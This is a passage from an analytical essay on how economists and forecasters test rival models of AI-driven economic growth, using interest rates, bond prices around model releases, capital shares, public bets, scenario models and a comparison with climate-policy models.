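AI experts and superforecasters also seem to have moved closer on timing. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' median date for a broadly capable AI system was 2046 and the superforecasters' was 2060. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, reports medians of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming such AI comes this century. The comparison is rough because the definitions and panels differ. The smaller gap fits the finding that people now disagree more about the economy than about AI. Moll and Imas, for instance, accept that AI's abilities are exploding but still expect growth of 4 to 5 percent.

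Past accuracy does not show whether to trust superforecasters or experts more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well overall on 38 tournament questions that had an answer by mid-2025. Both groups have underestimated AI progress. In the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14 percent on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. That is a reason to expect capable AI sooner than these panels do, but it is only weak evidence against their growth forecasts, which could be right even if their technology forecasts are wrong.

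### Do starting beliefs decide?

The article in Asterisk by the sceptic in the magazine's 2023 debate attributes the deadlock to weak arguments on both sides, which should not change anyone's mind much. People therefore keep the beliefs they started with, which come from a lifetime of evidence that mostly has nothing to do with AI. Economic models do not help, because a model like Jones and Tonetti's produces explosive growth under some assumptions and ordinary growth under others.

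Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, multiplies the odds of a claim by the strength of the evidence, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The table applies the rule to the tournament's two medians.

| Strength of evidence for explosive growth | Starting at 2.5% | Starting at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 40% |
| 10 | 20% | 77% |
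| 100 | 72% | 97% |

Evidence with a strength of 2 leaves the two people as far apart as before. In percentage points, even evidence with a strength of 10 widens the gap, from 22.5 to 57. A failure to converge therefore does not by itself show that the arguments were weak, and it is better to look at how far each person moved.

On that test, the explanation does not fully fit the tournament results. Superforecasters halved their odds. If the AI experts had responded to the same discussion in the same way, their median would have fallen from 25 to about 14 percent, but it did not move. The two groups apparently also disagreed about what the arguments showed. With so few AI experts, the difference could be due to chance, and the superforecasters may have reacted more to each other's low numbers than to any argument.

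People who know the same history can start with very different beliefs about whether growth will accelerate again. Growth has accelerated twice in about 10,000 years, after farming and industry began, which suggests a chance of roughly 2 percent per century. But the world economy now doubles every 20 to 30 years, while a doubling takes about 700 years at 0.1 percent growth. Someone who counts accelerations per doubling of output, rather than per century, will therefore think another one this century is much more likely. Two events are far too few to show which way of counting is better.

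Coey gives a more specific explanation, that economists take bottlenecks in production more seriously than AI researchers do. Economists may bring this belief from their training, but the explanation has an advantage over a general appeal to starting beliefs because people can test the belief by measuring how much a bottleneck holds output back. Fisher and Severini are more pessimistic, arguing that the dispute rests on philosophical views about the course of history and may never have a scientific answer. That seems right about whether history as a whole tends to accelerate, but it is too strong for the economic effects of capable AI, which the 2026 survey found to be the larger source of disagreement and which people will be able to observe.

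### What would count as stronger evidence

An observation is strong evidence if the two sides would have given it very different probabilities beforehand. Another impressive AI system is no longer strong evidence, because many people who expect modest growth also expect impressive AI. Another year of ordinary growth while automation is still slow isn't strong evidence either.

Evidence on the points where the theories differ would be more telling. Erdil and Besiroglu name four open questions: how strictly governments will regulate AI, how much physical bottlenecks will limit production, how economically valuable superhuman abilities are, and how fast automation can proceed. A group of factories that built most of its own equipment with almost no human labour would provide evidence on bottlenecks and the speed of automation. If its output kept growing quickly as it expanded, the sceptics'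 case would weaken, whereas an early halt caused by shortages of energy or materials would weaken the case for explosive growth.

US growth after AI reaches the survey's rapid scenario would be another test. Suppose the chance that growth will exceed 5 percent within five years of that point is 50 percent under the theory of explosive growth and 5 percent under the rival theory. If growth does exceed 5 percent, someone who initially gave the explosive growth theory a 2.5 percent chance of being right should raise that to about 20 percent, and someone who gave it 25 percent should raise that to about 77. If it does not, they should drop to about 1 and 15 percent respectively. Both sides would have to write down their probabilities in advance, because afterwards a believer could blame temporary frictions for slow growth and a sceptic could call fast growth a one-time gain.

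## Evidence available before the predicted date

A model that predicts explosive growth in 2060 also makes predictions for earlier years, so economists can already test it where rival models' predictions for those years differ. Output is often a poor measure for this test. For example, Jones and Tonetti's three scenarios share the same growth path for 75 years. Income shares can distinguish between models sooner because they respond more strongly than output to the elasticity of substitution.

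### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) looked for such early signs in US data. He defined a singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20 percent a year. In his example, information capital, such as computers and software, becomes 10 percent more productive each year, the workforce stays constant, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1.25. Because the elasticity is above one, information capital earns a growing share of income as it improves, and each further improvement adds more to output. *Failed Singularity Model*, a blog comment on the work, points out that growth therefore accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. Growth passes 20 percent a year at about the time capital's share of income passes 80 percent.

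Several series should change long before the predicted date. The table gives the results from a draft that Nordhaus (2017) circulated under the same title, whose data end in 2014 or 2015.

| Series | Why it should change early | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour | Growth can explode in this model only if it is above one | Close to one, so ambiguous |
| TFP growth | Fast-improving capital counts for more and more | Negative: it peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year in 2000–14 |
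| Capital's share of income | Information capital replaces labour | Positive: up by nearly 0.5 points a year since 2000 |
| Capital per unit of output, adjusted for quality | Capital grows ever faster than output | Negative: it fell slowly |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Investment moves to what improves fastest | Positive, but the share was still small |
| Productivity outside information technology | If statistics miss improvements in computers, the industries that use them should show unexplained gains | Negative: no broad acceleration |

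Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. He extended the trends behind the two positive results and estimated that capital's share would reach 80 percent around 2100, give or take 20 years, and that information capital would take more than a century to dominate the capital stock. These dates deserve little weight, because an approaching singularity would change the trends. If capital's share began to rise twice as fast in 2030, it would reach 80 percent around 2065.

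He also checked whether consumers shift spending towards goods whose prices fall fastest, which would raise growth without making it explode. Across 89 categories of consumption between 1929 and 2012, spending moved slightly the other way, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

The results count against one route to explosive growth, in which information capital gradually displaces labour. They are much weaker evidence about sudden full automation, because capital's share of income could stay fairly stable until machines took over the last tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's data, that share rose by only 7 percentage points between 1950 and 2023, although machines took over most of the tasks that people had done.

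### The same series today

Newer figures for productivity and income shares are similar to Nordhaus's. TFP growth in US private business has stayed slow. Jones and Tonetti's capital share for 2023 is 42 percent, only slightly above the roughly 40 percent that Nordhaus's trend implies for 2015, although the two data sets may not be fully comparable.

Investment in information capital has changed far more. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) found that combined capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025, and they put the 2026 forecast at $755 billion. This spending was equivalent to 3.3 percent of US private fixed investment in 2022, and they estimate that it will reach about 14 percent in 2026 and 19 percent in 2027. The comparison is rough because the companies also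 spend abroad and on things other than AI.

However, Nordhaus's test concerns the stock of capital, and AI equipment depreciates quickly. Suppose it loses a quarter of its value each year, other capital loses 5 percent, and both stocks grow by 3 percent a year. If AI equipment permanently made up 19 percent of investment, it would be only about 6 percent of the capital stock.

Wachter and Wachter use planned AI spending to infer what companies expect. If companies invest only when they expect to recover their costs, it implies that productivity in the AI sector has risen about 2.7-fold. AI then adds between 5 and 58 percentage points to cumulative US growth by 2030, depending on whether further productivity jumps follow. This is evidence about companies' beliefs, which can be wrong. Telecommunications companies also invested heavily in the late 1990s, when their spending peaked at about 1.5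 percent of GDP. AI spending is forecast to reach 2.4 percent of GDP in 2026, which is still far below what GATE's planner would choose.

### Why interest rates should rise

Bond prices are also evidence of what investors expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that transformative AI should raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates years before it arrives.

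Someone who expects to be much richer soon has little reason to save now and may prefer to borrow. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone has little reason to save either. If many people hold either belief, lenders offer less money and borrowers want more, so the real interest rate has to rise. The saving equation from the discussion of full automation, turned around and with *m* added for the yearly chance of extinction, gives the size of the effect:

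$$r = d + m + \eta g$$

If the discount rate *d* is 0.75 percent, the preference for steady consumption η is one, and there is no risk of extinction, the real interest rate is 2.75 percent when expected consumption growth *g* is 2 percent and 30.75 percent when *g* is 30 percent.

Share prices are harder to interpret. Extinction would make shares worthless. Fast growth would raise future profits, but it would also raise the interest rate at which investors discount those profits.

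Chow and colleagues also looked for the link between growth and interest rates in past data. They used inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, which measure real rates directly, and professional forecasts of inflation for 89 countries. Higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years. But the 10-to-20-year periods overlap, so the data contain fewer independent observations than they seem to. The data also include no growth rates near 30 percent.

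*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) put the US 30-year real rate at 1.6 percent in May 2023 and took low rates as evidence against the early arrival of transformative AI. By the end of March 2026 the rate was 2.75 percent, according to Halperin in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). He called this the highest level in 20 to 25 years, but still within historical norms.

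The table shows how high the rate would be if investors took AI seriously, using the equation to price a bond that makes a single payment after 30 years. Without AI, the rate is 2.75 percent. In the growth case, consumption grows by 30 percent a year during the last ten of the 30 years.

| Probability investors assign | 30-year rate, explosive growth | 30-year rate, extinction before the bond pays |
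|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.75% | 2.75% |
| 10% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 20% | 3.4% | 3.5% |
| 50% | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| 100% | 11.3% | Nobody would lend |

A 20 percent chance of either outcome adds less than one percentage point, because the bond's price depends mainly on the futures in which its payment is still valuable. If the theory is right, today's rates are therefore good evidence that investors do not confidently expect explosive growth within 20 years, but investors could still consider it a substantial possibility. Halperin similarly thinks rates can rule out a confident forecast of 30 percent growth in the near future, but that growth of 5 percent would be hard to detect.

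### Can markets be wrong about AI?

When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first published the argument, they allowed for two explanations of low interest rates. Either advanced AI is a long way off, or markets are badly underestimating it. Markets could be wrong if few traders believe in transformative AI and those few cannot bet enough to move prices.

Someone who expects transformative AI could profit by betting against long-term bonds. If the 30-year real rate rose from 2.75 to 4.75 percent, a 30-year bond with a single payment at maturity would lose 44 percent of its price. But if the rate first fell by one point, the price would rise by 34 percent, and a trader who had borrowed to make the bet might have to close it before rates rose. Winnings would also be worthless after extinction and less valuable in a world of plenty. The usual reply is that traders can profit before the event, as soon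 as other investors change their minds, but this reply is weaker if others become convinced only at the last moment.

People who expect transformative AI can also affect interest rates without trading bonds, by spending their savings. Some might instead keep saving for futures in which they survive. Chow and colleagues cite research linking mortality to saving, but people may respond differently to a threat to everyone than to the ordinary risk of dying.

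Changes in interest rates are hard to interpret because they can have causes other than expected growth. Halperin attributes the rise of roughly three to four percentage points since the pandemic low mainly to monetary policy and efforts to reduce inflation. Companies' borrowing to build data centres probably contributes something too. That borrowing would raise rates even if the data centres proved a bad investment, so a further rise would not by itself show that investors expect explosive growth.

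The theory may also be wrong about the direction in which interest rates move. In the model in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (Maresca 2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. According to Andrews and Farboodi, whose study of bond prices is discussed below, AI in this model shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets. People who mainly hold bonds may expect to become poorer even as the economy booms, so they want to save more. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca 2025) found that similar expectations could push rates up well before any breakthrough. The predicted direction therefore depends on who gains from AI and who sets the price of bonds.

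*Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If growth brings new products, for example, a rich person may still want to save for a medicine that does not exist yet. Uncertainty can also keep rates low. In Wachter and Wachter's model, expected long-run growth is about 7 percent a year, but the safe rate rises by only half a percentage point. The extra return investors demand for holding shares rises by about three points. These models make low rates much weaker evidence against explosive growth than the simple equation suggests.

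### Bond prices around AI releases

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2026), the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tested whether bond investors respond to AI. They collected 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They measured how yields, the interest rates implied by bond prices, changed around each release over two windows, one of 30 trading days on each side and one of 15. To see how often such changes occur by chance, they repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates from the same years.

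Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around the releases and stayed lower for weeks. At some maturities, the average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points. Inflation-linked bonds showed the same pattern. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, random dates would produce a result this extreme about 4 percent of the time for the shorter window and 13 percent for the longer one.

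Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases by how the median forecast date for general AI moved on Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier, but showed no significant change around the 13 where it moved later.

This is the opposite of what the simple interest-rate argument predicts for good news about AI. On that argument, the average release must have lowered investors' expectations of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or their estimate of the yearly chance of extinction or limitless abundance by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the growth effect would add up to 1.5 points, most of the economy's ordinary 2 percent growth. Investors are unlikely to have become so pessimistic because AI was improving faster than expected. Maresca's explanation fits the direction of the change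 better, as does the possibility that AI makes wealthy people richer and they save much of the gain. Another theory is that faster growth would make US government debt safer, but the cost of insuring that debt against default showed no strong pattern around the releases.

The result also rests on limited data. The 30 longer windows add up to about seven years, but the sample covers only about three, so the windows overlap. Andrews and Farboodi adjust for this, and no single release accounts for the result, though dropping certain pairs or trios of dates makes it statistically insignificant. Nvidia's share price showed no clear change, which is surprising if investors were learning important news about AI. An earlier version, *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), used only 2023 and 2024 releases and a somewhat different method, and estimated an effect about a third larger.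 The study gives some reason to think bond investors pay attention to AI, but it cannot show whether they expect faster growth.

### A public bet on growth before 2034

Forecasters can also commit themselves before the evidence arrives. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* sets out the terms of an August 2026 bet on US growth, in which Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho bet against the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, real GDP per person is at least 15 percent above its highest level in any quarter at least a year earlier, so a recovery from a recession does not count. The population figure would exclude AI systems even if statisticians began to include them.

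MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000, so it breaks even on average if the chance of such growth is 20 percent. These odds suggest only that one side thought the probability was higher than that and the other thought it was lower, so they are not a consensus forecast.

If MacAskill's side wins the bet, that would be strong evidence against forecasts of modest growth, though one extraordinary year could still be a one-time gain. A win for Moll's side would show much less, because Moll would still win if output per person grew by 14 percent every year from 2027 to 2033, making Americans 2.5 times as rich. The bet also ends well before the 10 to 15 years covered by Moll and Imas's argument, and most models of full automation do not imply explosive growth by 2033.

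A bet between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders, described in *Explosive Growth Bet*, is better suited to testing those models. It runs until 2043, and Barnett wins if either world output or world energy consumption exceeds its previous yearly peak by 30 percent. The energy condition would count a physical boom that GDP might measure badly.

### Three assumptions to watch

In May 2026, AI Frontiers traced the wide range of growth forecasts to three assumptions that people can test with data already available.

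Wages can provide early evidence on whether AI will keep struggling with work that is hard to verify, such as diagnosing a cough or teaching teenagers. If copywriters' wages fall while nurses, teachers and tradespeople keep theirs, that would support Acemoglu's view that AI can automate only a limited set of tasks. If wage gaps between occupations narrow faster than retraining can explain, AI is probably moving into harder work. But wages also respond to other forces, such as an ageing population, which could raise nurses' pay whatever AI can do.

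Another assumption is about how much institutions limit adoption. Rapid growth of AI use in health care and other regulated industries would suggest the barriers are temporary, while a long plateau would suggest they are lasting. The trend over several years matters more than the current level of use.

The remaining assumption is that AI can automate innovation. More patents per research dollar or more successful drug trials would support this, but the most informative evidence would be discoveries increasing with computing power instead of with the number of researchers. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic is an early sign of this, though only within AI research.

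In May, AI Frontiers judged that three indicators favoured the sceptics: AI use was below 10 percent in most sectors, wage gaps had not narrowed, and scientific productivity showed no upturn. These readings favour modest growth for the next few years, but models in which automation speeds up later predict the same readings.

### Indicators and the models they favour

The indicators below are not independent of one another. For example, enthusiasm about AI could raise both investment and interest rates without any change in what AI can do.

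| Indicator | Latest reading | A large, lasting rise would favour | No rise would favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital's share of US business income | 42% in 2023 | Nordhaus's model, or automation nearing completion | Weak links, though full automation could still come later |
| US business TFP growth | 0.6% a year in 2003–2022 | Jones and Tonetti's fast calibration, or research feedback | Acemoglu's forecast, or slow automation |
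| AI spending relative to US private investment | 7% in 2025, 14% forecast for 2026 | Models in which output buys more computing power, if revenue keeps pace | Models with modest returns to AI |
| US 30-year real interest rate | 2.75% in March 2026 | Widespread belief in explosive growth or extinction, if other causes are ruled out | No model clearly, since theories disagree |
| AI use in regulated industries | No sign of rapid spread by May 2026 | Models in which frictions only cause delay | Models with lasting institutional limits |
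| Research results per dollar | No upturn by May 2026 | Research feedback, if results increase with computing power | Bottlenecks in research |
| Speed of AI progress at Anthropic | About twice its earlier pace in October 2026 | Research feedback, if the pace keeps rising | A one-time gain from AI assistance |
| Machines built with almost no human labour | Little sign so far | Full automation with reinvestment | Physical weak links |
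| US output per person | No year of 15% growth when the bet began | Fast automation, if growth passes 15% before 2034 | Modest growth until 2033, with little bearing on later decades |

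## Using a model that cannot yet be tested

Governments and companies have to make some decisions before the evidence can distinguish between rival models. They may have to decide whether to expand unemployment insurance or build power plants while the data still fit both modest and explosive growth. An untested model can help, but how much it helps depends on whether its result is a forecast, a scenario or a demonstration that something is possible.

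### Forecasts, scenarios and demonstrations

A forecast is a statement about what will happen, ideally with a probability, that anyone can later compare with the outcome. The 2.5 percent growth that economists expected in the 2026 survey is an example. A finance ministry can use such a forecast to plan a budget, which requires estimates of the most likely tax revenue and the likely error.

A scenario describes what would follow if certain inputs held, but not how likely those inputs are. The ministry can use one to test a plan, for instance by checking whether its unemployment fund would survive an unemployment rate of 12 percent. It can't tell from the scenario how much to spend on protecting the fund, because that depends on how likely such unemployment is.

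A demonstration shows that a surprising result follows from coherent assumptions, as Aghion, Jones and Jones did for growth that becomes infinite at a finite date. It refutes the claim that the result is impossible and can justify funding research into whether the assumptions are true, but it is a poor reason to change a budget.

Forecasters can also start from a scenario's premise and predict what would follow. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes such conditional forecasts from the 2026 survey. Respondents expect that if AI improves extremely fast by 2030, only 55 percent of adults will be working or looking for work by 2050, and the richest tenth will own 80 percent of wealth. These forecasts allow for how people and governments would respond, whereas a model includes a response only if someone has written it into the equations.

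### From AI's abilities to jobs and wages

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, the paper behind the three US cases for 2030, presents a detailed scenario model. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published it in September 2026. Anthropic sells AI, so it has an interest in how people judge AI's effects. The direction of any bias is unclear, because predicting large gains in output might attract investors, but predicting large job losses might attract regulation. Readers can check the work because the equations are public and an online tool lets anyone change the inputs.

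The model divides workers into two groups. Managers, professionals, sales staff and office workers make up 62 percent of employment, and AI can affect only their tasks. The rise in TFP is approximately

$$\text{TFP gain} \approx s_L \times m \times d \times a$$

Here *s*ₗ is labour's share of income, *m* is the share of human tasks that AI can affect, *d* is how often people use AI for those tasks, and *a* is the productivity gain from each use, in logarithms. The formula is close to Acemoglu's. In the substantial case, the four numbers are 0.6, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.45, which multiply to 0.032, a gain of about 3 percent.

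GDP rises by 8.3 percent in that case, much more than TFP, because firms also add machines. They need more capital because AI automates three quarters of the work it affects, and the capital stock ends up 14 percent larger than without AI. The extra capital adds roughly 5 percentage points to output, and higher unemployment subtracts about half a point.

Wages rise more slowly than output because work moves from people to machines. The average wage is 2.1 percent higher than it would be without AI. Office workers gain nothing, while electricians, carers and others whose work AI cannot do earn 5.9 percent more, because demand for their work grows with the economy.

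Unemployment comes from two frictions. First, office wages fall only gradually towards the level at which firms would employ everyone, so firms lay people off in the meantime. Second, those people struggle to change occupation. In normal times, an hour spent looking for work in the other occupational group is about as effective as ten minutes spent looking in one's own. That falls to five minutes in the substantial case and to between two and three in the extreme case.

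| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human tasks AI can affect | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for them | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain per use | 35–57% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Uses in which AI replaces the worker | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | – | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
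| GDP growth in the final year | – | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Office wages compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme case, growth is 15 percent over the last twelve months and averages about 10 percent a year from mid-2026 to the start of 2030. Workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, while income from capital is 81 percent higher. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer worth about 9 percent of GDP would restore office workers' lost income and still leave everyone else more than 20 percent better off. No government has made transfers on that scale in response to a new technology.

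This calculation is a good use of a scenario, since it shows that there would be enough money for compensation if the inputs held. The results for wages and jobs are less secure than the result for output because they depend heavily on how much new capital investors supply when the return on it rises. The baseline assumes that capital grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in what firms pay to use it. If it grows by only 1 percent, the average wage in the extreme case is 9 percent lower than without AI, instead of 10 percent higher. GDP is still 21 percent higher than without AI.

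The unemployment figure also depends on how fast wages adjust. In the extreme case, if office wages could fall at once, they would end up 42 percent lower than without AI, and only 2.6 percent of office workers would be unemployed. If wages adjusted very slowly, they would be 3 percent higher than without AI, but 24 percent of office workers would be unemployed. Economists have no agreed value for this speed, so a government preparing for the extreme case should plan for both mass unemployment and deep wage cuts.

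### What the scenarios leave out

The model has no advanced robots, which is largely why Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030. The omission matters most for workers outside offices, whose wages rise by a third in the extreme case because machines cannot do their jobs. Yet in *Transformative AI*, a lecture at the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) listed robots that build more robots and devalue physical labour among the developments that could come "soon" in an AI take-off. If such robots came before 2030, an accountant who had retrained as an electrician could lose that occupation too.

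The scenarios also omit government responses, as Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* acknowledges, along with recessions, financial crises, catastrophes caused by AI, and the possibility that unemployed people spend less, causing others to lose their jobs. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* adds political opposition to data centres and demands to pause AI development. Some of these omissions make the scenarios too optimistic and others too pessimistic. For example, weak spending would increase unemployment, while retraining programmes might reduce it.

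Research adds little even in the extreme case, where AI enlarges the stock of ideas in 2030 by only 0.6 percent. In the model, AI does not change research's share of GDP, and new ideas do not automate further tasks, so the model cannot produce the kind of runaway growth that Davidson and colleagues simulate. Anthropic thinks the extreme case would probably require AI that improves itself, but such improvement enters the model only through the assumed productivity gains. The scenario therefore cannot show whether AI could start improving itself that fast.

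Anthropic reports that some outside economists who read a draft regarded the extreme case as a thought experiment. Others thought the modest case understated effects already visible in the data. Several more doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all.

Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults about the inputs and ran the answers through the model. The median result was GDP 8.6 percent higher by 2030, close to the substantial case. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the simulations used the substantial case's values for every input the survey did not cover, including the supply of capital. The public's guesses about AI are also not evidence of what AI will do.

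### Close in time, far from the data

Even in a forecast for 2030, the inputs for the extreme case are far from present data. According to the model's starting values, people did about 1.4 percent of human work with AI in mid-2026 (14 percent of tasks multiplied by 10 percent use). Over the next three and a half years, that share must grow threefold in the modest case, ninefold in the substantial case and 21-fold in the extreme case. Korinek and colleagues base the starting values on surveys of firms and records of how people use Anthropic's AI, Claude, but the values for 2030 are assumptions.

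A short horizon can push some inputs further from past experience, because the same change must happen faster. In the extreme case, the capital stock is 56 percent larger in 2030 than it would be without AI. Including ordinary growth, that is an increase of about two thirds in three and a half years. The model starts with capital worth three and a half years of output, so investment would have to average roughly three quarters of US output, compared with about a quarter without AI. Part of the money could come from abroad, and data centres take only a year or two to build, but no large economy has invested at that rate. The same increase in capital would be unremarkable over 20 years.

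The economists in the 2026 survey expected growth of only 3.5 percent even with rapid AI progress, so they evidently thought something would hold back the economy's response, perhaps slow adoption, scarce capital or politics. The comparison with the 15 percent figure is rough because their forecasts extend to 2050, while that figure is for a single year.

### The dispute over climate models

Climate economists have argued for longer about models that extrapolate far beyond their data. Their integrated assessment models link emissions to temperature, temperature to economic damage, and damage to human welfare. The US government has used three of them to estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the harm done by emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. Regulators can then compare that harm with the cost of preventing it.

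Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, called climate-economy models close to useless for choosing policies. He mainly criticised the damage function, the equation that turns warming into lost output. Modellers choose its numbers so that 2 to 4 degrees of warming causes small losses, in line with common opinion. No theory or data support its shape beyond that range, and Pindyck described such functions as "completely made up".

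The function's shape matters a great deal at high temperatures. The following table compares two functions, 1/(1 + *cT*²) and 1/(1 + *cT*³), where *T* is warming in degrees Celsius. In each, *c* is set so that 3 degrees of warming costs 2 percent of output.

| Warming | Output lost, squared term | Output lost, cubed term |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| 3°C | 2% | 2% |
| 6°C | 7.5% | 14% |
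| 8°C | 13% | 28% |

Data on small temperature changes could hardly distinguish the two, much as data on small changes in capital cannot reveal the elasticity of substitution.

The discount rate has an even larger effect. Nicholas Stern chose parameter values that imply a rate of about 2 percent a year, and William Nordhaus chose values that imply 5.5 percent. Damage of $100 a century from now is worth about $14 today at Stern's rate and less than 50 cents at Nordhaus's. Mainly because of this difference, and much less because of the choice of model, Stern's analysis implied a social cost of carbon above $200 a ton, while Nordhaus put it at around $11.

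One proposed remedy is to give each uncertain parameter a range of values and run the model thousands of times. Pindyck (2015), in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, argued that this achieves nothing if nobody knows the right ranges or even the right equation. It may also make matters worse, since a large computer model gives a guess a "veneer of scientific legitimacy". His example was the *Limits to Growth* models of the 1970s, which people trusted partly because solving them took a computer. The models predicted economic decline as minerals ran out, but they ignored how rising prices lead people to use less of a scarce material and look for substitutes.

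*Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Metcalf and Stock, 2017) defended the models on the practical grounds that regulators need a number and that a credible one requires a model. *The Role of Integrated Assessment Models in Climate Policy* (Metcalf and Stock, 2015) compared the models with five alternatives, including expert judgement, and found the models the best tool available. One of the criteria was that courts should not find the resulting number arbitrary.

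Another defence is that experts who give an opinion also rely on a model, but keep it in their heads, so it is better to write the assumptions down. Pindyck replied that a modeller's equations are already one expert's opinion, and that a much simpler calculation would make this obvious. In his example, experts agree that in 50 years there is a 20 percent chance of losing 10 percent of GDP, a 10 percent chance of losing 30 percent and a 5 percent chance of losing half. The expected loss is 7.5 percent of GDP, and anyone can see where that number comes from and dispute it.

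The Anthropic Institute's model gives some support to both sides. Because its assumptions are explicit, a reader who examines them can work out that a 32 percent rise in output from AI requires investing three quarters of output. An expert's guess of 32 percent would not have revealed this. But the paper also gives the extreme rise in GDP as 32.4 percent, although another defensible value for the supply of capital would change it by ten points. This false precision misleads people who read only the result.

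### Does the comparison fit AI?

The comparison with climate models fits best where an equation's shape determines the result. Damage functions and production functions both match the small changes observed so far, but economists apply them to much larger ones. Detailed results can also mislead in both fields, as when GATE gives a growth rate for a particular year.

Physics places at least some limits on how much the planet can warm, but no comparable theory predicts when machines will be able to do all work. However, economists can correct economic models of AI much sooner than scientists can correct climate models, because surveys of AI use appear every year, while the climate takes around 50 years to settle after a rise in carbon dioxide. Korinek and colleagues expect their scenarios to diverge mostly after 2027.

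Forecasts of AI's effect on output are more open to evidence than estimates of the social cost of carbon. Those estimates depend on the discount rate, which no measurement can settle because it is partly an ethical choice about what we owe to future generations. The AI forecasts depend on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is a fact about production, even if it is hard to measure. Judging whether the growth would be good for people still raises ethical questions.

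Metcalf and Stock's practical defence is weaker for models of AI. A regulator who weighs the cost of a rule against the emissions it prevents needs a figure for the social cost of carbon, but few decisions about AI need a single growth rate for 2050. A government that wants to protect displaced workers, for example, can compare how its policy would perform under several models.

### Choosing between policies when models disagree

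It can be reasonable to act before a model can be tested. Pindyck supported a carbon tax despite his low opinion of economic models of climate change, because he saw the tax as insurance against a small chance of catastrophe, and governments could adjust it as they learned more. The same reasoning applies to AI if preparation costs little compared with the harm it might prevent.

A hypothetical government is deciding whether to build a new income-support system for displaced office workers. One model predicts modest change and the other predicts extreme change. The payoffs below, in billions of dollars, are invented for illustration.

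| | Modest model is right | Extreme model is right |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | −500 |
| Prepare now | −20 | −100 |

If the modest model is right, preparing wastes $20 billion. If the extreme model is right, it saves $400 billion. Let *p* be the probability of the extreme model. The two policies have the same expected payoff when

$$-20(1-p) - 100p = -500p$$

which gives *p* = 20/420, or about 4.8 percent. Above that probability, preparing is better on average, even though the modest model is still far more likely to be right. In general, the threshold is *c*/(*c* + *b*), where *c* is the cost of unnecessary preparation and *b* is the benefit of preparation that turns out to be needed.

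People who disagree about growth can therefore agree about policy. In the next table, one official gives the extreme model a 2.5 percent chance and another gives it 25 percent, matching the two medians in the 2022 forecasting tournament. The benefit stays at $400 billion.

| Cost of unnecessary preparation | Threshold | Official at 2.5% | Official at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 1.2% | Prepare | Prepare |
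| $20 billion | 4.8% | Wait | Prepare |
| $200 billion | 33% | Wait | Wait |

Their disagreement affects the decision only in the middle row. In the other two, more research on growth would change the policy only if it shifted one of their views by a lot.

The weights should apply to payoffs, not to the models' predictions. With even odds, averaging the unemployment rates in the modest and extreme cases gives about 8 percent, which neither case predicts. A support system built for 8 percent would be too large in the modest case and too small in the extreme one. Counting models as votes would also be a mistake, because five models that share one production function provide little more evidence for it than a single model does.

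Officials who do not trust any probability can look for a policy that does tolerably well whichever model is right. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of climate-economy models, covers this approach, which is called robust decision making. In one version, officials compare each policy with the best choice in hindsight and pick the one whose worst shortfall is smallest. Waiting could turn out $400 billion worse than the best choice, and preparing at most $20 billion worse, so they would prepare.

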